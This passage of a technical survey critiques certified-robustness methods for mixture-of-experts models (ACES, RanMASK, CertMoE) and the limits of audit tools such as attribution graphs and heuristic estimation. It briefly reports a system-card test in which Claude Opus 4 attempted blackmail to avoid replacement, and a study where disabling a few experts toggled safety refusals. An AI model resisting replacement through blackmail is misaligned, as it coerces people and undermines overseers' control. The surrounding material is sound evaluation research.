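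A fixed order of addition doesn't help if an expert has a token limit, because a full expert still can't take more tokens. An answer depends on the request alone only if the model has both batch-invariant arithmetic and routing that doesn't depend on other requests. PatchCleanser's guarantee, for example, assumes that a masked picture gets the same label in use as it did during verification. If two labels are nearly tied, a different batch could change the label for the same picture.

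## Certificates for gated and mixture-of-experts models

Certification is still possible when a model changes experts often. A verifier can work out which experts the router could select anywhere in a set of inputs, then check all of them. Researchers have used this approach to certify image classifiers that choose between two networks. CertMoE tries to do the same for language models with dozens of expert layers, but its argument has gaps.

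### Certify the choice, then the branches

Suppose a selector $s$ sends each input $x$ to one of several branches, so that the model's output is $f_{s(x)}(x)$. Let $B$ be the set of inputs to certify and $P$ a pool of branches. Then

$$s(x') \in P \;\text{ and }\; f_i(x') = y \;\text{ for all } x' \in B,\ i \in P \;\Rightarrow\; f_{s(x')}(x') = y \;\text{ for all } x' \in B.$$

Switching between branches is harmless here because every branch in the pool gives the same label. A pool larger than necessary is also safe, but it can leave correct answers uncertified.

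In the earlier gate example, expert 2 handles inputs where A is 8 or 9, and fails only when B = 7. If A can vary from 3 to 7, the pool contains only expert 1, and every value of B passes. If A can vary from 6 to 8, the pool contains both experts, so the verifier can't certify B = 7. The verifier also couldn't certify B = 7 for the range 3 to 7 if its bound on the gate were too loose to exclude expert 2, even though the model makes no mistakes in that range.

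A mixture-of-experts language model makes such a choice for every token in every expert layer. Each choice needs its own pool, which must be valid for every vector the earlier layers could produce.

### Choosing between a certified and an accurate network

Müller, Balunović and Vechev introduced a design with two branches, called ACE, in 2021. One branch is a network trained to be easy to certify, and the other is a more accurate network without guarantees. With $s(x)$ equal to 1 or 0, the system computes

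$$f(x) = s(x)\, f_{\text{certify}}(x) + (1 - s(x))\, f_{\text{core}}(x).$$

To certify an answer, the verifier must prove that the selector keeps choosing the first branch and that this branch keeps giving the same label. ACE used deterministic verifiers, which don't scale well to large networks. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) replaced them with randomized smoothing in *Robust and Accurate* and called the result ACES.

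In ACES, the selector and the certifiable network each take a vote over many noisy copies of the picture. If the selector's choice is certified up to a distance of 0.8 and the label up to 1.2, the whole system is certified up to 0.8. Either vote could give a wrong certificate by chance, so each is allotted half of the allowed error probability. When the selector certifiably chooses the accurate network, the system returns that network's answer without a guarantee. When the selector's choice can't be certified, the system returns a label only if both networks agree.

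The selector that worked best uses the entropy of the certifiable network's output, rather than a network of its own. The entropy is low when the certifiable network strongly favours one label, and the selector chooses that network if the entropy is below a threshold. The table shows the effect of the threshold on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the certifiable network and an EfficientNet-B7 as the accurate one.

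| Entropy threshold | Sent to the certifiable network | Correct on unaltered pictures | Certified at distance 0.5 | Certified at distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

With a threshold of 0.1, the system is almost as accurate as the EfficientNet and keeps about two thirds of the certificates that the ResNet could provide at distance 1.0. At that distance, the selector's choice is certified for 31.8% of pictures and the label is also correct and certified for 28.2%, so most pictures have no guarantee.

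ACES is a routed model that can be verified in parts. Horváth and colleagues note that one can evaluate the component networks separately and then compute the certificates for any combination of them. But ACES makes only one choice per image, between two complete networks, and makes it by a vote designed to be certified.

Zhang, Xu, Hu and Wang also used two models to balance robustness and accuracy, in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025). Wang and colleagues describe that paper as a study of output sensitivity and robust training. In general, a system that blends the outputs of two models in fixed proportions has no selector to certify. Let the robust model have weight $\lambda$ and a certified lead of $m$ for the right label, measured in probability. At worst, the other model gives all its probability to a wrong label, so the blend is safe if

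$$\lambda m > 1 - \lambda.$$

If the certified model has a weight of 0.8, a certified lead of more than 0.25 is enough to guarantee the combined prediction whatever the other model outputs, even if that model is a mixture of experts with unstable routing.

### Hiding words at random

CertMoE builds on RanMASK, a smoothing method for text introduced in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023). RanMASK classifies many copies of a text, each with a different random selection of words hidden, and returns the most common label. Its threat model lets an attacker replace a limited number of words with anything.

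Suppose the text has $h$ words, each copy shows $k$ of them, and the attacker changes $d$. The probability that a copy shows at least one changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}.$$

Copies that hide every changed word are identical to copies of the original text. The model therefore does the same computation on them, with the same experts, and gives the same label. The attacker can affect only the other copies. Let $p$ be the share of the original text's copies that get label $c$, and let $\beta$ be the same share among copies that show at least one of the positions under attack. Even if the attacker changes the label of every one of those, the new share $p'$ satisfies

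$$p' \ge p - \beta\Delta.$$

If the right-hand side is above 0.5, the label is safe. The proof works for any classifier that always gives the same text the same label, so routing that depends only on the text can't invalidate it.

The proof requires hiding a lot of words. The quantity $p - \beta\Delta$ is the share of copies that hide every changed word and also get label $c$, so it can't exceed $1 - \Delta$. A certificate is therefore possible only if more than half of the copies hide every changed word. If 20% of the words are hidden, a single changed word is hidden in only about a fifth of the copies, so this method can't certify any text against even one change.

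The version of the proof that compares the top two labels leads to the same conclusion. In the worst case, the attacker lowers the winner's share by $\Delta$ and raises the runner-up's by $\Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.8$, the winner would need a lead of more than 1.6, but the largest possible lead is 1.

### Estimating a worst case from an average

An earlier method for images, by Levine and Feizi, in effect sets $\beta$ to 1, the largest value it could have. Zeng and colleagues argue that $\beta$ is usually smaller, which would allow more certificates. But $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker changes, so a proof has to use its largest value over all possible choices. Zeng and colleagues instead estimated its average over random choices, found it very close to $p$, and used $p$ in place of $\beta$.

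This substitution can produce a false certificate. Suppose a method hides 60% of the words in a review, and the label depends heavily on one word. The 40% of copies that show this word are all classified as positive. Of the 60% that hide it, three quarters are positive, so the total positive share is $0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85$. With $\beta = 0.85$, the bound is $0.85 - 0.34 = 0.51$, and the method certifies the review against any change of one word. But if an attacker replaces that word and every copy that shows it becomes negative, the positive share falls to 0.45 and the label flips. The true $\beta$ for this word is 1, which gives the correct bound of 0.45.

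Even with this substitution, the formula can't justify some of the published radii. It reduces to $p(1 - \Delta) > 0.5$, which is impossible if at most half of the words are hidden. Yet Zeng and colleagues report a median certified radius of one word on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with only 20% of the words hidden. This is probably due to a counting error. Their procedure tests increasing numbers of changed words, starting from zero, and appears to return the first number that fails instead of the last that passes. Any text that the model classifies correctly with enough confidence would then get a radius of at least one.

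A later replication is consistent with this explanation. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) ran RanMASK on the news dataset AGNews with the same kind of base model, RoBERTa. When they hid 80%, 90% and 95% of the words, the median radii were 2, 4 and 4, compared with 3, 5 and 5 in the original paper. Differences in training could also have contributed to the gap.

All these results come from dense models. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) also used $p$ for $\beta$, with a BERT model and a second model that fills in the hidden words. It reports a median radius of one word on AGNews with only 10% of the words hidden, where the formula would require $0.1p > 0.5$. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise estimated $\beta$ by sampling, for BERT models that rank search results. The problem with $\beta$ therefore arose before anyone applied the method to mixtures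 of experts.

### How CertMoE works

CertMoE, the method of Wang and colleagues, tries to prove that the router stays within a pool of experts, and then certifies a network restricted to that pool:

1. Run the model on a masked copy of the text. In each expert layer, count how many tokens select each expert, and record the $K$ most popular experts, where $K$ is the number that each token uses.
2. Repeat this for many masked copies. Let $q_e$ be the share of copies in which expert $e$ is among the $K$ most popular.
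3. Rank the experts by $q_e$ and put the top $Z$ into the pool. For Qwen1.5-MoE on SST-2, the pool contains 12 of the 60 experts.
4. Find the largest number of changed words for which the $K$ experts with the highest $q_e$ must still come from this pool.
5. Build a subnetwork by blocking every expert outside the pools. The router computes its scores as before, then picks the top $K$ from the remaining experts.
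6. Apply RanMASK or a similar method to the subnetwork.
7. Return the smallest radius from steps 4 and 6, over all layers.

For step 4, each $q_e$ can change by at most $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ now refers to the selection of an expert. The pool is therefore safe if

$$\min_{e \in \text{top } K} q_e \;-\; \max_{j \notin \text{pool}} q_j \;>\; 2\beta\Delta.$$

If the weakest of the top $K$ experts has a share of 0.7, the strongest expert outside the pool has 0.1, and $\beta\Delta$ is 0.2, the attacker can lower the first share to 0.5 and raise the second to 0.3. The outside expert still can't displace any of the top $K$. In practice, the method uses a lower confidence bound for the first share and an upper confidence bound for the second.

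The chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound). If the error probability is $\alpha$ for each of $L$ layers and $\delta$ for the subnetwork, the total is at most $L\alpha + \delta$. Wang and colleagues allow 5% for all the layers together and 5% for the subnetwork, so at most 10% of certificates should be wrong.

### What the attacks found

The experiments covered Qwen1.5-MoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Phi-3.5-MoE. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects 6 of 64 experts in each of 27 layers, and Phi-3.5-MoE selects 2 of 16 in each of 32. Each model classified 100 texts from SST-2 and 100 from AGNews, which has four topics. The experiments used both RanMASK and SelfDenoise. SelfDenoise has a language model fill in the hidden words before classification. Both methods hid 20% of the words and used 100 copies of the text for each prediction and 500 for each bound.

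Three attack programs then searched for synonyms or misspellings that changed the prediction without altering more words than the certificate allowed. The table shows how many of the 100 texts received a certificate and what share of these certificates the attacks broke, first without CertMoE and then with it.

| Model and base method | SST-2, certified | SST-2, broken | AGNews, certified | AGNews, broken |
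|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, RanMASK | 94 → 64 | 33% → 6% | 89 → 78 | 10% → 6% |
| Qwen, SelfDenoise | 96 → 42 | 39% → 12% | 84 → 81 | 18% → 17% |
| DeepSeek, RanMASK | 89 → 44 | 39% → 9% | 72 → 31 | 30% → 6% |
| DeepSeek, SelfDenoise | 86 → 22 | 39% → 0% | 65 → 36 | 14% → 11% |
| Phi, RanMASK | 94 → 38 | 36% → 0% | 89 → 27 | 8% → 0% |
| Phi, SelfDenoise | 90 → 31 | 36% → 0% | 89 → 26 | 20% → 0% |

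CertMoE reduced the share of broken certificates in every row, but often only slightly on AGNews. It also withdrew many certificates and roughly doubled the running time. The attacks test only a small part of what a certificate covers, so a rate of 0% doesn't show that all the remaining certificates are valid.

The results depend heavily on the size of the pool. Requiring exactly the same experts certified nothing. Wang and colleagues give these figures for Qwen1.5-MoE on SST-2 with RanMASK:

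| Experts in the pool, out of 60 | Certified, out of 100 | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 64 | 6% |
| 24 | 69 | 45% |
| 36 | 84 | 48% |
| 48 | 93 | 41% |
| No CertMoE | 94 | 33% |

With 24 experts or more, CertMoE's certificates failed more often than those it was meant to correct. The explanation given is that a large pool constrains the routing too little. In a sound method, though, enlarging the pool can't make the certificates unreliable. It makes step 4 easier to pass, but the subnetwork then has to keep its label with more experts available. No more than about 10% of certificates should fail, whatever the pool size.

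The smallest pool's better results may come mostly from replacing the model with one that is harder for these attacks to fool, and less from filtering out bad certificates. With 12 experts, the attacks broke 4 of 64 certificates, and with 24 they broke 31 of 69. If the same 64 texts were still certified with 24 experts, at most five of the 31 broken certificates belonged to newly certified texts, so at least 22 texts withstood the attacks with 12 experts but failed with 24. The attacks appear to have targeted the smoothed subnetwork, which is a different classifier for each pool size.

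### Whether routing is to blame

The masking proof and the theorem for Gaussian smoothing both allow for routing. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that existing certificates fail on gated and mixture-of-experts models because the experts change. If a third of the certificates fail when at most a tenth should, something other than the theorem must be wrong.

The share of hidden words is enough to explain the failures. With 20% of words hidden, a valid version of RanMASK would have certified none of the SST-2 sentences against a one-word change, yet the baseline certified up to 94. If the baseline used the published procedure with the apparent counting error, almost every correctly classified sentence would have received a radius of at least one. The attacks would then only have had to find the sentences where changing one word changes the classification.

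CertMoE doesn't correct this problem. Its condition for the subnetwork is that the winning label's share $\pi_y$ exceeds any other share $\pi_j$ by more than $2\gamma\Delta$, where $\gamma$ plays the role of $\beta$. Only about 20% of copies hide a given changed word, so at least $\pi_y - 0.2$ of all copies show it and get the winning label. This means that $\gamma\Delta$ is at least $\pi_y - 0.2$, and the condition implies

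$$\pi_y - \pi_j > 2(\pi_y - 0.2), \quad\text{or}\quad \pi_y + \pi_j < 0.4.$$

The top two shares add up to 1 with two labels and to at least 0.5 with four. The condition therefore can't hold on either dataset, except perhaps for extremely short texts where rounding matters. The certificates CertMoE issued can't follow from its own theorem with $\gamma$ at its defined value. Wang and colleagues write that they estimated both constants from sampled probabilities.

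They also tested RanMASK with 40% of the words hidden. One of the attacks still broke 34% of the certificates, compared with 31% when 20% were hidden, and they took this as evidence that the masking rate isn't the cause. But a valid certificate requires hiding more than half of the words, so neither setting could have produced one.

The paper has no dense model for comparison. If dense models of similar quality failed just as often under the same attacks, routing would not be the explanation. The closest evidence is from Zeng and colleagues, whose dense RoBERTa model classified 92.7% of SST-2 sentences correctly with 30% of the words hidden. It classified only 12.9% correctly under attack by TextFooler, one of the programs used against CertMoE, but that attack could change more than one word, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Another useful test would be to run the mixtures of experts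 with 80% or 90% of the words hidden and $\beta$ set to 1. If more than 10% of those certificates failed, the cause would have to be a fault in the implementation, such as the same text getting different labels in different batches.

Without CertMoE, the attacks broke 36% of Phi's RanMASK certificates on SST-2 and 8% on AGNews. Routing doesn't obviously explain this difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that a news topic is harder to change with a few words than a sentiment, which could produce a similar difference in a dense model.

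### Popular experts and individual tokens

Even with valid constants, step 4 would not show that the subnetwork behaves like the original model. That requires every token's experts to be in the pool, and CertMoE checks only the experts that are most popular across the whole text.

Suppose a model uses one expert per token and, for a ten-token text, routes six tokens to expert 1, three to expert 2 and one to expert 3. A pool of experts 1 and 2 passes the containment check because it includes the most popular expert, expert 1. But the subnetwork can't use expert 3, so it routes that expert's token to expert 1 or 2, and its output can differ from the original model's even before an attacker has changed anything. If that token is the word "not", the difference could change the label.

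The mismatch could be large in the tested models. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the router picks four of 60 experts for each token in each layer, so a 20-token text involves 80 selections per layer. Of the 487,635 possible sets of four experts, only 495, or about 0.1%, lie entirely within a given pool of 12. Selections aren't random, and the pool contains popular experts, so the share of tokens whose four experts are all in the pool must be higher than that. But the containment check doesn't guarantee that the share is close to 100%.

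One could repair the argument by giving each token its own pool. This would be difficult for the words under attack, because the attacker can replace them with any word in the vocabulary. In the first expert layer, the pool for a changed word would have to include every expert that the router selects for any possible replacement. Attention would then carry the change to other tokens, and the verifier would have to bound those tokens' router scores in all later layers.

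The final step of CertMoE's proof has another gap. It equates the original model's answer on the changed text with the subnetwork's vote over masked copies. These can differ because the original model processes the complete text, while the vote uses copies with missing words. Keeping every token inside its pool would only ensure that the original model and the subnetwork agree when given the same text. Suppose a model classifies a 20-word sentence as positive only if four particular words are all present. It classifies the complete sentence as positive, but when four words are hidden at random, only 38% of copies contain all four required words, so the vote is negative. As with Gaussian smoothing, the certificate could cover only the vote.

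### Text certificates that work for any classifier

A developer who wants a valid certificate for a routed text classifier doesn't need to analyse the routing. Huang and colleagues delete words at random instead of masking them, and their proof assumes nothing about the classifier's internals. It also covers inserted and deleted words, which RanMASK's proof does not. If each word is deleted with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, the winning label's share is at least $\mu_1$ and the runner-up's at most $\mu_2$, then the certified number of edits is

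$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p_{\text{del}}} \frac{2 + \mu_2 - \mu_1}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

With vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05 and 80% of the words deleted, the logarithm is about 2.7, so the certificate covers any two edits. The logarithm falls to about 0.4 if only 20% of the words are deleted, which is too low to certify even one edit. A unanimous vote wouldn't be enough at that deletion rate either.

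Huang and colleagues trained a dense RoBERTa model on texts with deleted words. On AGNews, with 80% of the words deleted, it classified 93.3% of texts correctly, compared with 94.8% for an undefended model, and the median certificate covered two edits. On a dataset of real and satirical news averaging 385 words per article, with 95% of the words deleted, its accuracy was 92.1%, compared with 94.2% for the undefended model, and the median certificate covered eight edits. Each certified answer took 5,000 runs of the classifier, which would require a lot of computation for a large language model.

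The sentiment of short texts is harder to classify, because a copy with words hidden may not show enough of them to judge by. In tests by Zeng and colleagues on SST-2 sentences, accuracy fell from 92.4% with 20% of the words hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden. With 90% hidden, the model did no better than chance.

A certificate against arbitrary word changes may not even be desirable for such sentences. One attack on the RanMASK baseline changed "n't" to "i't" in a sentence that said an opera "is n't a favorite". The certificate required the label to stay negative, although the change removed the only word that made the sentence negative.

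## What partial checks tell an auditor of a large model

The text certificates in the previous section cover one label at a time, and only for a classifier that votes over many altered copies of its input. A company that sells a chatbot usually runs the model once per answer and wants to make claims about everything the model writes. Nobody has a certificate that broad for a large language model, so an auditor has to rely on partial checks. Each kind of check supports a claim about the whole model only if an additional assumption holds.

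| Check | What it shows by itself | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on short prompts or excerpts | The model handles these texts well on their own | The surrounding text doesn't change how the model handles them |
| Tests of one expert or component | How that component responds to the inputs tried | The rest of the model sends it only inputs like these, and no other component causes the failure |
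| Explanation of a single prompt | Which parts of the model contributed to one answer | The explanation omits nothing important, and the model works the same way on other prompts |
| Failure rate in a random sample | The rate for inputs of that kind, within a stated error | Inputs in use come from the same distribution, and the reviewers recognize failures |

Published safety reports consist largely of test results. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an invented scenario in which Opus 4 is given emails showing that it is about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. With one version of the emails, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, and the rate changed when the testers changed the emails. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require knowing how often users put the model in such a situation. The card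 gives many results of this kind, along with the company's assessment of the risks, but no proof that covers all inputs.

### Prompts and the answers that follow

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) compares the experts that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, selects for the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in computer code. The selections are similar in the first layer but less so in later ones. A test of a word in one context may therefore never run the experts that handle it in another.

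The router itself is simple. For two tokens with vectors $h$ and $h'$, its scores differ by at most

$$\|W_r h - W_r h'\| \le \|W_r\|\,\|h - h'\|,$$

so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. An auditor could rule out a change of expert by proving that a word's vector barely moves when the context changes. But attention mixes the context into the vector, so this proof would be about as hard as the original problem.

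Testing how a model reads prompts can also mislead an auditor about how it writes answers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, choosing those that a single handwritten paragraph used most. The model still predicted the words of prompts on four topics almost as well, with a loss less than 10% higher, but its loss rose substantially on text that included generated answers. An auditor who tested only prompts would have concluded that the other 20 experts in each layer hardly mattered.

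When gpt-oss processed a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, its later layers used nearly the same experts for both, but the selections diverged as it generated its answer to the question. This may be partly due to the fixed format in which gpt-oss begins its answers, since a model without this kind of reasoning format didn't show the same effect. In another model, though, similar expert use on two prompts didn't predict similar use in the answers. Tests of a model that writes long answers therefore need to include those answers.

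### Do experts have separate jobs?

If each expert had one stable job, a mixture of experts might be easier to audit than a dense model. An auditor could list the jobs, find the experts that matter for a given risk and test those thoroughly. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) makes the strongest case for this. The researchers tried to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and pieces of LaTeX code, from the activity of a few neurons. A single neuron was often enough in mixtures of experts, while dense models usually needed several. The advantage was larger in models that select a smaller share of their experts. A mixture with one billion active parameters did better than a dense model from the same family with seven billion.

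The comparison favours the mixtures in one respect, because Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, so a model with 64 experts per layer had 64 chances for each one that a dense model had. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, and this routing had already narrowed the kinds of text involved. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) also found less mixing of concepts in mixtures of experts, but only in toy models trained on synthetic data.

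Herbst and colleagues then had a language model write a one-sentence label for each of several hundred experts, based on the texts where the expert's output was largest. One expert, for example, closed brackets in LaTeX. A second language model used each label to pick which of 20 new texts the expert had been active on. Most labels scored above 0.8 on the F1 scale, which combines the share of active texts found with the share of selected texts that are correct. The researchers also wrote new prompts to match the labels of 30 experts. The matching expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, the router didn't select it in 80% of cases.

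A label can score highly on such a test without covering everything the expert does. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, looked for the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity, identified by a separately trained network, that often corresponds to a recognizable concept. They sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one group if it had a single topic, and into about 17 if the features were random. The average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, a smaller open model. One expert responded both to instructions for the C compiler and to herbs and spices.

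This pattern may result from training. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Developers also usually train routers to spread tokens evenly across experts. If a training batch contains only a few topics, the router has to divide each of them among many experts.

The two studies used different tests, which helps explain why their scores look contradictory. Half of Herbst and colleagues' test texts were positive examples, so a scorer that always answered "active" would have got 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative examples, so the same scorer would have got 0.26. They also counted a match only if the context fitted the label, and didn't limit the positive examples to texts where the expert had its largest effect. On this test, Herbst and colleagues' labelling method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Lasy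 and colleagues' own method, which describes an expert by many features at once, scored 0.49 and 0.60.

Even 0.49 leaves an auditor with many errors. In one version of the method, the explanations for gpt-oss-20b selected on average about 64% of the texts on which an expert was active, and the expert was active on 47% of the texts they selected. If an expert were active on 15 of 100 texts, its explanation would select about ten of them, miss five and wrongly select 11 others. An auditor who used these explanations to choose which experts to test could easily leave out one that handles the dangerous input.

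Other studies find that routers use the same experts for many subjects. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, grouped exam questions into nine fields, such as mathematics, law and biology, and ranked the experts by their average router weight in each field. In three models, the overlap between the top experts for different fields averaged about 0.87. OLMoE selects eight experts per token, and two fields that share seven of their top eight have an overlap of 0.78, so most pairs of fields had nearly the same top eight. However, the study normally measured the weights at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, which could make the overlap between fields higher there than elsewhere in the text.

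A router can favor an expert for one kind of input even if that expert has no separate function. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared router weights for Hebrew and English text. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts were weighted toward one of the languages, compared with only about a quarter in a Nemotron model. Lasy and colleagues also cite a study in which disabling a small set of experts reliably turned a model's safety refusals on or off. This shows that the refusals depend on a small part of the model that someone could remove, but not that these experts do nothing else or that every harmful request reaches them.

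Expert labels can help an auditor find problems, but they can't justify leaving the other experts untested. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating the labels as tentative and warn against relying on interpretability alone to guarantee safety.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

Another way to audit a model is to explain individual answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used method for this, developed at Anthropic. Researchers train a replacement for the model's dense layers, built from features, most of which are inactive on any one token. For a given prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, whose arrows indicate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

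To make these contributions add up, the method treats the attention weights as constants. The graph therefore traces how the content $v_j$ reached position $i$, given the weights $a_{ij}$. It doesn't trace why those weights, and so the route, came out as they did.

For some answers, the choice of route is the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Their graph shows that the answer "B" came from the letter B in the list of options, but not how the model identified B as correct. If someone swapped the dates in options B and C, the right answer would be C, but a graph with the old attention weights would still carry the letter B to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

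The dense layers aren't fully explained either. The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. When studying a single prompt, the researchers add error terms that make the replacement match the original exactly, but nobody knows what these terms represent. Auditors often most want to understand unusual inputs, such as a malware request with scrambled spelling. When the model refused one such request, almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show what had caused the refusal.

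A graph also describes the model's behaviour only near one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by strengthening or suppressing features and comparing the effects with the predictions. The predictions were reasonably good for features a few layers later but much worse for features many layers later. Replacement layers have since improved. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures the share of influence on the answer that passes through features without passing through an error term, and reports a gain of 0.04 over a standard method across 100 prompts. That score measures how well features explain the dense layers, so even a perfect score would leave the attention weights unexplained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a circuit study from April 2026, still holds the attention weights fixed.

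### Why the model attended there

An attention score is a product of two vectors, so it can be split up too. If each vector is a sum of features plus a remainder, multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a^{(i)} \cdot W f_b^{(j)} + \text{terms that involve a remainder},$$

where $f_a^{(i)}$ is the contribution of feature $a$ at position $i$ and $W$ combines the query and key matrices. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add this calculation to attribution graphs. With about 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs to consider for one attention head and one pair of positions, although often only a few of them matter.

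For the question about the war, the researchers found that certain heads attend to a feature that marks correct answers. Weakening this feature on option B and adding it to another option changed the model's choice. It remained unclear how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because error terms hid some of the inputs. Another prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". The heads that retrieve "Sally" attend to names of aunts and uncles. To suppress this behaviour, the researchers had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. An auditor who disables one head and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the head plays no part.

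Explaining an attention score doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores at other positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions for every position, but they still have to look by hand for the other positions that matter. They present case studies and don't measure how much of the model's attention their method explains.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do measure coverage. Their method searches for a small set of signals from earlier layers whose removal brings a particular attention weight below a threshold. It recalculates the whole softmax after each removal, so it takes competition into account. They applied it to 100 sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. A language model then described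 each signal in a few words, and another judged whether the description fitted new examples. The share of signals with a description that passed was:

| Model | Signals tested | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13,406 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% |

A description only had to fit strong examples of the signal more often than it fit random text, by more than chance would explain, to pass. So the figures don't mean that researchers understand 63% of GPT-2's attention. Coverage was lowest in the largest model, but three models from different families aren't enough to establish a trend. All three are also far smaller than commercial models.

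The same study suggests that an explanation of one prompt may not carry over to others. In GPT-2, the signals depended on which of the two people the sentence mentioned first, while in Pythia they depended on small changes in wording. When the researchers translated the task, the models reused many of the same components but often with different signals. An auditor who explains why a model refused an English request therefore has little reason to assume that the explanation holds when the request is in French, or even when it is rephrased in English.

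Some methods work only if the auditor knows in advance what to look for. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B that find the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruit. They isolated the part of the queries and keys that encodes five categories. Swapping this part between two items moved much, but not all, of the attention from one to the other, so the heads must also use something else. Such methods can test a suspicion about a model, but they won't reveal a trigger that nobody has thought of.

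*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that one feature of a token can determine its attention score while a different one determines its effect on the output. Several groups are working on more complete accounts of attention. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides each attention score among pairs of pieces of the model's weights. A team at Fudan University has added interpretable attention components to circuit tracing, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes the resulting graphs available for Qwen3-1.7B.

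### Estimates instead of worst cases

The earlier limit on how often two classifiers disagree follows from a general rule. If $n$ inputs drawn at random from a distribution produce no failures, the failure rate on that distribution is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, whatever the model's architecture. As before, this limit doesn't cover an attacker who searches for rare failures.

Sampling also requires many inputs when failures are very rare. To show that the failure rate is below one in a billion, a tester would need about three billion inputs without a failure. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues avoid sampling, but their bounds soon become useless when worst-case errors compound.

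The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposes a middle way. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set it out in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). For any two quantities $X$ and $Y$,

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X, Y),$$

where $E$ is the average and the covariance measures how the two vary together. The proposal is to assume that the covariance is zero until someone finds a reason why it isn't, then add it to the estimate. Suppose 100 errors are each +1 or −1. A worst-case bound on their sum is 100. If the errors are independent, the sum is typically around 10, and the chance that it exceeds 50 in either direction is less than one in a million.

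Unlike a proof, an estimate of this kind can be wrong. If two safety filters each miss one harmful request in 1,000, assuming independence gives a joint miss rate of one in a million. But if both filters miss the same requests, the true rate is one in 1,000. The estimate stays far too low until someone notices that the filters rely on the same features and corrects it. The estimate is meant to improve as people find more of the model's structure, without requiring a complete proof at any stage.

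Attention is an example of why that structure matters. Suppose two positions have values that are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a head attends only to the larger value, or equally to both if they are the same. Each position gets half the attention on average, and the average value is 0, so assuming that the weights and values are independent gives an average output of 0. The true average is 0.5, because the head outputs 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the other. The difference comes entirely from the covariance between the weights and the values. A useful estimate for a routed model therefore has to include how the content determines the route.

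So far, the results are for small models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the chance of particular output tokens in transformers with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000. The best methods oversampled inputs likely to produce the token, then corrected for the oversampling. Methods closer to ARC's proposal fit a simple distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated from it. They did worse but still beat ordinary sampling. In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed.

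### Steps small enough to check

An older idea, from Paul Christiano, is to change the system so that short tests are enough. His *Security Amplification* (2016) and related posts describe a system that answers a hard question through many small steps, each given only a small piece of the problem. When a step has fewer possible inputs, there are fewer attacks for testing to miss.

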